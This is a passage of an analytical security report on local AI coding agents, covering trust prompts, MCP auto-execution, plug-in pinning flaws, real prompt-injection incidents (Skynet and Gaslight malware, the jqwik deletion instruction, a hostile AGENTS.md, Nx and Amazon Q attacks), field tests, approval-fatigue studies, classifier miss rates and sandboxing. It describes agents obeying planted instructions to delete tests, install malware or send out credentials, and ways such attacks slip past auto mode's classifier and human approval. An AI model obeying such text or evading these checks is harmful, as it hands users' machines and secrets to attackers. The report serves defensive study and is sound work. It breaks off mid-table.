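Even when nothing runs before users agree, they may not realise what they are agreeing to. Claude Code used to ask, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) records that this didn't properly explain that answering yes let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Users could easily have thought they were only allowing it to read them. Anthropic treated the unclear wording as a security issue and changed it.

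The two attacks by Datadog Security Labs mentioned earlier both start after the user has given approval. In Codex, the project's settings named an MCP server, which Codex started as soon as the user opened the project. In Claude Code, the project's settings made Git, which the agent runs in the background, start a program from the project.

Codex has a second safeguard for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. Codex shows the user each new or changed hook and won't run it until they approve its exact definition. But the MCP server in Datadog's test didn't go through this review. Approving a hook also doesn't cover the contents of any script the hook starts, so the script could change later without Codex asking for approval again.

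Datadog provides a search for suspicious settings but warns that a clean result doesn't prove a project safe. Missing a single hiding place can be enough for an attack to succeed. Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine without sensitive passwords or keys. Its post doesn't report a response from either vendor. Microsoft has found attackers using the same general approach, in malicious projects that ran code as soon as developers opened and trusted them in VS Code.

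In May 2026, Adversa AI compared the trust questions in the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted, and all preselected "yes", so the user only had to press Enter. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI warned about them without listing them, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI didn't mention them.

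Adversa AI tested Claude Code 2.1.129 and showed that a project could approve its own MCP server. The server started with the user's full privileges before the model had done anything. Adversa AI's harmless version of the attack opened the computer's calculator.

Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It considers the trust question the security boundary for all of a project's settings, so a user who says yes has consented to everything in them. In its view, the product is working as designed unless code runs before the user answers, which would break that boundary.

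Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can decide where the boundary goes, but argues that users haven't given informed consent. Trusting a folder enough to have an agent read it is different from agreeing to run a program that can read every other file in the account. Before version 2.1, the question included a warning that a project's MCP settings could execute code, and users could choose to open the folder with MCP servers turned off. The newer version has neither the warning nor the option, and users instead confirm that the project is "one you trust".

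The newer question mentions that Claude Code will be able to execute files, so Anthropic can fairly say that it covers more than reading. But it refers to files in the folder, while an MCP server can also reach SSH keys and other projects. Anthropic also gives some settings much more prominent warnings. If a project's settings would turn on bypass mode, for example, Claude Code shows a separate warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence. That may explain the difference, but it doesn't help a user realise that the MCP server is at least as dangerous as bypass mode.

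The question is particularly awkward for someone who is opening a folder to find out whether it's safe. They don't yet know enough to say yes, but the agent won't work normally unless they say it. A third answer that let the agent read the files but kept the project's own programs from running would suit them much better.

### Plugin4Shell

Users can also run a stranger's code by installing a plug-in that gives the agent new abilities. Red Hat (2026) points out that every part of a Claude Code plug-in inherits the user's permissions. A plug-in can also call scripts and MCP servers that the user never approved individually, because the user only "consented to an install".

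A safe plug-in can become hostile if its author changes it or someone else takes over its repository. To guard against this, a marketplace can pin the plug-in to a reviewed version by recording a fingerprint unique to it. The agent should then install only that version.

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plug-in's pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plug-in's repository could make the agent install different code, which would run with the user's access. The agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. As in 0DIN's demonstration, the user's computer could run something other than what a reviewer had approved.

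The fix is for the agent to compare the code it installed with the fingerprint and stop if they don't match. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic made this kind of fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything when the hostile version arrives. But the victim must already have the plug-in, and the attacker must control its repository. AIR says the flaw affected millions of agents, by which it means agents that were vulnerable, not agents that were attacked. AIR has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells its own plug-in marketplace, which it says was not affected. But the patches from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence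 that the flaw was real.

### Why vendors reject some reports

Security teams usually decide in advance which reports they will treat as vulnerabilities. Flaws like CVE-2025-65099 are easy cases. Claude Code was supposed to wait for the user's answer but didn't, so Anthropic could fix the code and tell users which version to install.

Friendly Fire fell outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but Milanov and Khlaaf contacted the companies and offered to help them reproduce the attack. Their account doesn't explain why the policies excluded it. The reason was probably that the harness had not violated any definite guarantee and there was no obvious line of code to correct. The user had chosen a mode in which the agent could run commands without asking, and the model made a bad decision about one of them. Anthropic's reply to wunderwuzzi, that the behaviour was working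 as designed, suggests similar reasoning.

Vendors have some good reasons to limit what they count as a vulnerability. If every text that misled a model counted separately, the list would never end, and fixing one entry would do little about the next. It also makes sense to distinguish a broken security check from a feature that the user has turned on. But a vendor's policy only determines what it will handle as a security flaw. It doesn't make the user's files safer, and most users have never read it.

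Users also have less to act on when a report is rejected. They can protect themselves against CVE-2025-65099 or the Claude Code version of Plugin4Shell by checking their version number and updating. Friendly Fire has no CVE number in AI Now's account and no fixed version, so users can't tell from the version number whether their agent would still run the program.

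## Attacks found outside the laboratory

People have found text aimed at AI agents in real malware, in a popular programming library, and on a company's computer. No one confirmed that the text gave an outsider control of a user's machine in any of these cases. The worst confirmed harm came from Nx, a hijacked software package that used local agents once it was running. The publicly known attacks are therefore milder than those researchers have demonstrated on their own machines, but the public record is very incomplete.

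### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. The program's author had named it Skynet and included a message telling any language model that might examine it to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware.

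The attack failed when Check Point Research tested the code on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both models carried on with their analysis. The program itself looked half-finished. For example, it tried to read the user's SSH key but only printed what it found.

A more serious example reached VirusTotal in May 2026. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that can copy browser data and the file where macOS stores passwords, and can give its operator a shell. SentinelLABS has high confidence that it belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about problems like expired sessions, full disks and memory shortages, apparently meant to make an AI analyst give up or refuse to continue.

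Both attackers wanted to influence the analyst's verdict, not to take control of the analyst's computer, and neither told the model to run anything. A model that believed the Skynet message would have called the program clean, and one that believed Gaslight's messages might have stopped before reaching a verdict.

If an agent wrongly tells a user that a download is safe, the user may open it and start the malware. Limiting what the agent can run would not prevent this.

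SentinelLABS studied Gaslight without running it and doesn't report that the messages fooled any AI tool. It lists two similar cases: a malicious package that opened with a fake prompt injection, and the leaked code of the Shai-Hulud malware, which contained a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it.

### The jqwik maintainer's instruction

On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link, who maintains the Java testing library jqwik, released a version that told coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. It printed this instruction whenever someone ran their tests. Snyk (2026) points out that Link wrote the instruction on purpose and that nobody had broken into anything. Link objects to generative AI, and the release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. But people running the tests in a terminal would not normally have seen the instruction.

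Anyone who updated to this version and had an agent run the tests was exposed. The agent didn't need to open any of Link's files, because the instruction arrived in the test results.

In a report to Anthropic dated 27 May, quoted in a Whonix Forum post, a user described finding the instruction during a Claude Code session. The model, Opus 4.7, had pointed it out and refused to delete anything. According to The Hacker News (2026), the AI Now researchers behind Friendly Fire also mention that Claude Code stopped this attack. The article contrasts this blunt instruction with the researchers' less conspicuous one.

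Some other agents apparently obeyed. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* and ThreatCluster's *Jqwik Developer Embeds Bot-Targeted Code Deletion in Testing Framework* (2026) both report that users lost tests. These are second-hand summaries, and Snyk wrote a week after the release that the impact looked limited, so it's unclear how much anyone lost. Link's next version, 1.10.1, included an explicit clause against AI use.

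A sandbox like Codex's would have confined the damage to the project folder, where a developer who uses Git can usually restore committed files. It would not have prevented the deletions, because it lets the agent edit files in that folder.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

The attack closest to the one this report describes came to light in October 2026. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's monitoring software stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package, on a customer's machine. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering advice and presented the installation as a step to complete before the user's task.

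The agent had accepted the instruction, and only a separate check by the software blocked the installation. None of the package's code ran, so there was no confirmed harm. Forever Security then gave the same file to Codex in a virtual machine, and Codex installed and ran the real malware. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of the company's tests, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026).

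Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file with this name to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything, but it didn't establish that this happened here. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim in the subtitle of Forever Security's report that attackers are dropping agent instructions into Downloads folders from the web.

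About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. That makes them potential targets, but the company describes only one malicious file.

### Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install. Coding agents played a part in three well-known cases. The attackers who targeted Amazon Q and Nx got in through ordinary security weaknesses and planned to use agents afterwards. Cline was breached through an agent, but that agent ran on GitHub's servers, not on a user's computer.

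Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that an access token with too many permissions let an attacker add code to the extension's public repository. That code was automatically released in version 1.84.0. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) says the code was meant to call the Amazon Q agent on the user's computer and tell it to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources.

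The attacker had made a syntax error, so the code never ran, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July, six days before AWS published its notice. It also reports more than 964,000 installations, but that is the total since the extension's launch, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0.

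The Nx attack a month later did a lot of damage. Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, had 4.6 million downloads a week at the time, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. According to BeyondMachines, the attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub jobs to steal a token for publishing to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. They used it to publish eight malicious versions, which stayed up for just over five hours.

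When a developer installed one of these versions, a script ran automatically. Snyk found that it looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's agent on the computer, then started them with their safeguards off and prompted them to search for sensitive files. The malware tried to use any of these agents that were installed, even if the user hadn't asked them to examine anything.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* says the attackers stole thousands of developers' credentials, and Hive Pro's *s1ngularity Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports more than 6,700 exposed private repositories. These totals don't separate what the agents found from what the rest of the malware stole. The script already had the user's privileges and could have searched the disk by itself, so the attack would probably have been serious even without the agents.

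Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up an automated job in which Claude read each new issue, a bug report or request that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that Claude could run shell commands, so an issue's title could trick it into running an outsider's code. This job had limited permissions and didn't hold the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache with the job that did. The outsider could plant files in the cache to run code in the publishing job and steal its credentials.

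Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the job within half an hour and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

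Cline CLI 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The post-mortem reports no stolen user data and says that OpenClaw poses no security risk. The claim about risk seems too generous because, although OpenClaw isn't malware, it can act with the user's privileges, and these users hadn't chosen to install it.

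On the users' own computers, the package manager ran an installation script, as it would for any package. This part of the attack involved no error by the model.

Attackers have also planted settings files for agents in real projects. Falcon Internet (2026) reports that in June 2026 attackers used a contributor's stolen account to add such files to 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. CoderLegion describes a worm whose settings run its program whenever someone opens the project in an editor or starts an agent session. Uninstalling the infected package doesn't remove these settings, so the program can run again the next day. These attacks use the automatic execution that Datadog and Adversa AI had demonstrated with harmless programs.

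### Agentjacking: a field test

Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, tested an attack on other organisations' agents in June 2026. The attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Many websites publish a key that lets their visitors' browsers send these reports, and anyone can use that key to send fake reports.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes fake reports that included a supposed solution. When a developer asked an agent to fix the errors in Sentry, the agent fetched the report and followed the solution, which ran a Tenet-controlled package with the developer's privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that agents followed the fake solutions even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

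Tenet found 2,388 organisations with keys that could be used to submit a fake report, and says more than 100 agents acted on such a report. It calls this controlled testing, but says some of the agents were at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the tests covered automated cloud pipelines as well as Windows and Mac computers, so the count may include agents that were not local.

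Dividing 100 by 2,388 (about 4 percent) doesn't give the attack's success rate, because many of the 2,388 organisations may not have connected an agent to Sentry, or may not have asked it to fix anything during the test. Infosecurity Magazine gives a success rate of 85 percent across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, presumably counting only cases in which an agent read the fake report. That figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

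The test is good evidence that agents in real use, under their owners' settings, will run a stranger's code, but it doesn't show that criminals have used the technique.

A second field test had similar results. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that agents had installed code inside corporate networks because websites' documentation for language models contained outdated references. Researchers found such references on 120 domains, and criminals could have claimed them first.

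### Why nobody knows how often these attacks succeed

A success rate needs two numbers: how often agents read hostile material, and how often that leads to a compromise. Nobody has either.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts it observed. This figure isn't a reliable estimate of h, the share of hostile projects in the earlier calculation of a user's risk, because it counts prompts rather than projects and the organisations that Check Point monitors may not be typical. A detector can also flag harmless text or miss a real attack, and a detection doesn't mean that the attack worked.

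Compromises are hard to count because they can look like normal work. A security practitioner writing on zerberos-blog notes that after an attack like Tenet's there is no malware on the disk and no strange login, only a developer's tools doing what they usually do. The same writer suspects that most organisations keep no record of what their agents read before acting. Forever Security noticed the file in the Downloads folder only because the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious. The campaign behind that package had gone undetected for about two years, so the same installation might have raised no alert earlier.

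Security companies also choose what to publish. Cornelißen (2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising. Tenet has a similar interest. In August it reported that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable to a related attack (Coker, 2026, *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*), but a vulnerable company has not necessarily been attacked. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, so the published cases could make the problem look bigger or smaller than it is.

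Later accounts can also describe a possible attack as one that happened. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) states in its headline that one fake report hijacks agents "across 2,388 organizations", but that is the number of organizations Tenet found exposed. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), states that the malware causes AI tools to misread or abandon their analysis. SentinelLABS reported only that the malware was built to do this. Anyone who counted incidents from headlines or database entries would count both as successful attacks.

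The number of published attacks depends on how many succeed, what share of those victims notice, and what share of the noticed attacks someone publishes. Five published cases could mean that five attacks succeeded and all were noticed and published, or that 1,000 succeeded, victims noticed 5 percent, and a tenth of those were published.

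## Studies of human approval and automated checks

Approval by the user or a second model is the most obvious candidate for the independent barrier that, according to the argument, is missing. It only helps if the dangerous action reaches the reviewer, and several of the attacks described earlier bypassed review. For example, the hostile Git settings in GitSpawn started a program without any prompt. Even when an action reaches the reviewer, they have to recognise the danger and stay attentive after dozens of harmless requests.

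### What a prompt leaves out

An approval prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run. If the command deletes a named folder, the user can judge it from the text. But many commands name a script or a package, and their effects depend on files the prompt doesn't show. A request to run a project's tests looks the same whether the test files are harmless or send the user's keys to a stranger. To find out, the user would have to read the test files, everything those files load, and the test runner's settings, which is roughly the work they wanted the agent to do.

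Willison describes a project whose instructions include fetching model files with a particular package before running the tests. The package has a sensible name but steals all the data it can find. Willison can't see how any version of auto mode would protect against this, and a person reading the same command would have no more information than auto mode does.

People also read permission prompts selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 31.8 percent said they check which file a request names, 25.2 percent said they focus on the command or title, and 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Read-only access helps avoid accidental damage, but it still allows a hostile README into the agent's context.

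### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest test of whether people stop dangerous commands comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

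The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same ones. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Two imperfect reviewers may therefore give much less protection than their separate catch rates suggest, because they tend to miss the same things.

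The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests after approving many harmless ones.

The 13.6 percent figure probably doesn't apply exactly to people's own computers. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people tend to relax in a test environment. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual.

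The test's use of an openly dangerous command matters more for judging attacks by hostile files. Anyone who read the prompt carefully should have had a good chance of noticing the command, so the test mostly measured attention. A competent attacker would choose a command that looks like a normal part of the task. Both the testers and the classifier would presumably do worse against such a command, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse.

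Anthropic was also testing its own product, although an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions. Its article doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 percent, at least for openly dangerous commands.

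### A different prompt gave a different result

People can do much better than 13.6 percent under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, for example by reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

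The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved. Participants saw only 18 prompts and should have refused more than a third of them, so they had little time to get tired and good reason to stay alert. The study doesn't separate these effects. It also involved an overeager assistant, not an attacker trying to make an action look innocent.

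In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight routine ones through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46 percent of the time. A check that correctly flags an action can therefore lose much of its value if it leaves the decision to the user.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Yan found that this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who were asked to approve every action.

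### How people handle prompts in ordinary use

The 97 percent approval rate that Anthropic cites for Claude Code's prompts is weaker evidence of carelessness than it sounds. If 99 percent of prompts are for harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would approve 99 percent of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably safe, but points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. This shows that people do object when they have something substantial to read. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the comparison is little evidence of how they judge danger.

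Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It also reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear from the wording whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which means the user has turned off nearly all prompts before the agent reads any files.

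In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that frequent approval prompts can make people less safe by pushing them to set broad rules or grant full access.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 percent of respondents said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

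Carefully reviewing the code an agent writes doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

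Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Neither this sample nor Salerno and colleagues' was representative of all developers, and people may misremember how they respond to prompts.

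### How auto mode decides

Vendors have responded to approval fatigue mainly by letting another model decide what to approve. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

In Claude Code's auto mode, screening happens both when text comes in and when the model proposes an action. Anthropic describes the current order of decisions in its documentation, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design of the classifier:

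1. When a tool returns a file, a web page or other output, a detector on Anthropic's servers scans it before the model reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector adds a warning to the context. The suspicious text stays there too.
2. When the model proposes an action, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow it, block it or force a prompt. It suspends rules that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command.
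3. Claude Code lets read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without further review.
4. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. In the original design, the classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the model receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

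When Claude Code calls the classifier itself, it sends the user's messages, the agent's actions and the contents of CLAUDE.md. It leaves out the files and web pages that the agent has read, so a hostile README can't address the classifier directly. It also leaves out the model's explanations, so a hijacked model can't argue for its own command. If a file persuades the agent to send passwords to a strange website, the classifier can block this without having read the file, because the user never asked for it. (A stranger could still reach the classifier if the CLAUDE.md came with a downloaded project.)

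This design has a weakness when a command runs a script that came with the project. Claude Code leaves the script's text out of what it shows the classifier, so the classifier, much like a user looking at an approval prompt, must judge the command without seeing what the script contains. If the agent wrote the script, the classifier can judge its text because it is part of an earlier action.

The default rules also treat the project as the user's own. The working folder counts as trusted, and the classifier allows the agent to install any library that the project's files list as a requirement, even if the project was downloaded and a stranger wrote that list. The rules require the classifier to block downloading and running code, but it may have to infer from the user's messages that the whole folder came from someone else.

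Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions made it the default on the other plans. People who had already chosen a different default could keep it. The current documentation warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety".

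### How auto-review differs

Codex relies first on its sandbox and then on its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

The reviewer also works from different evidence than Claude Code's classifier. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives relevant tool outputs along with the user's messages and the proposed action, and can look up missing details itself. It could therefore notice that a script from the project does something strange, which the classifier might have no way to see. But this also exposes the reviewer to text written by an attacker. The agent's current turn stops after three denials in a row or ten among the last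 50 reviews.

### How often the automated checks miss

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the company's outside test of auto mode. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for safety, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, covering general failures, data theft and other safety threats. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested it again, including with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

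Anthropic reports that, on this unseen set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and unseen sets together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The results on the unseen set are good evidence that the improvement wasn't just memorisation. The miss rate on new attacks is probably a little higher than 7 percent, because that figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. Anthropic also doesn't say that Apollo revised its attacks in response to the stronger classifier, as a determined attacker would.

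An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a much higher miss rate. It tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the agent's authority was deliberately ambiguous, for example about how many items it could change. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode, running with Sonnet 4.6, let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, partly because file edits in the project folder skip the classifier. Among the types of action that the classifier does review, it still missed 70.3 percent of those that exceeded the agent's authority.

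| Check | What it had to catch | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Openly dangerous commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, original design | 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, original design | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, after strengthening | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% | Anthropic |
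| Auto mode with Sonnet 4.6 | Actions beyond an ambiguous authorisation | 81% | BestHub |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The rates depend heavily on the kind of action. Anthropic found that when the original classifier missed dangerous real actions, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Someone who asks an agent to get a project running has arguably agreed to its set-up steps, so a misleading README could exploit the same weakness.

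The low figure for prompt injections covers attempts to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering, auto-review missed 9.8 percent, though they considered many of the misses too minor to matter. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

### Safer than a tired user

Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Besides running the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, as graded by a model. Users chose their own modes, so if people tend to switch to manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would show more harm even if the approval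 prompts were reducing it.

These results are consistent with the AI Now Institute's view that neither people nor classifiers are enough. A classifier can be far better than a tired user and still let through a well-designed attack like Friendly Fire. Auto mode may also intervene at the wrong moment. Willison (2026) notes that it sometimes kept the agent from stopping harmful code that was already running.

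Blocking an action doesn't necessarily end an attack, either, since a hijacked agent can propose another. If each dangerous command had an independent 11 percent chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.89³). Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough guide. If the classifier blocks all three, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user. Users would probably give that prompt more attention than one of many routine prompts, but Yan's participants approved nearly half of the actions that a model had correctly referred to them.

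Anthropic considers auto mode substantially safer for people who would otherwise bypass every check, but for someone who carefully reviews each action it is "arguably a regression". A person examining a suspicious download has good reason to be that careful. But even careful reading won't reveal what a script will fetch from a server once it starts, so they also need to limit what the script can access.

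## Tests of limiting what the agent can reach

Approval prompts and classifiers only work if a person or a model recognises the dangerous action. Another approach is to accept that the agent will sometimes make bad decisions and limit the damage those decisions can do. Anthropic calls this containment, which means controlling what an agent can do instead of supervising what it does.

A phishing exercise at Anthropic shows why limiting what an agent can reach might be necessary. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the exercise led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to collect login details for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, even a model that ignored every instruction in a file would have had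 no reason to ignore it. Limiting which files the agent could read or which servers it could contact would have worked however convincing the instruction was.

### How sandboxes, containers and virtual machines work

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox makes the kernel give particular programs less access than the user has. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the limits also cover any script or program that a command starts, so they would apply to `greet` too. Network traffic has to go through a proxy, a separate program outside the sandbox that can block connections.

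A container gives programs their own set of files, plus any folders the user chooses to share, so they can't open the user's other documents. However, containers normally use the host computer's kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in that kernel may be able to escape. gVisor, which Anthropic uses for code that runs in its claude.ai chatbot, reduces this risk by putting a second kernel between the container and the host's. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor adds roughly 20 to 40 percent to the time it takes to read a file from start to finish.

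A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so hostile code would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. *SideKernel* (2026) considers small virtual machines more secure than containers for this reason, but says it's harder to rank them against Seatbelt, which shares the host's kernel but also enforces its rules there. Stronger isolation can take more work to set up. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that containers and small virtual machines can be excessive for a Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

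None of these barriers is perfect, and sandboxes in real products have had flaws, including CVE-2026-39861 and CVE-2026-25725.

### One hostile file in four settings

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a downloaded project's tests, and one of the test files is malicious. When run, the file searches for SSH keys and private documents, tries to send them to the attacker, changes other files in the project, and tries to install a program that starts at login. The model doesn't detect the attack. The table shows what the attacker gains if the barriers work as intended.

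| Where the tests run | Keys and documents | What the code can change | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's account, with no sandbox | Can read and send all of them | Any of the user's files, and the programs that start at login | Control of the user's account, and access to any servers the keys open |
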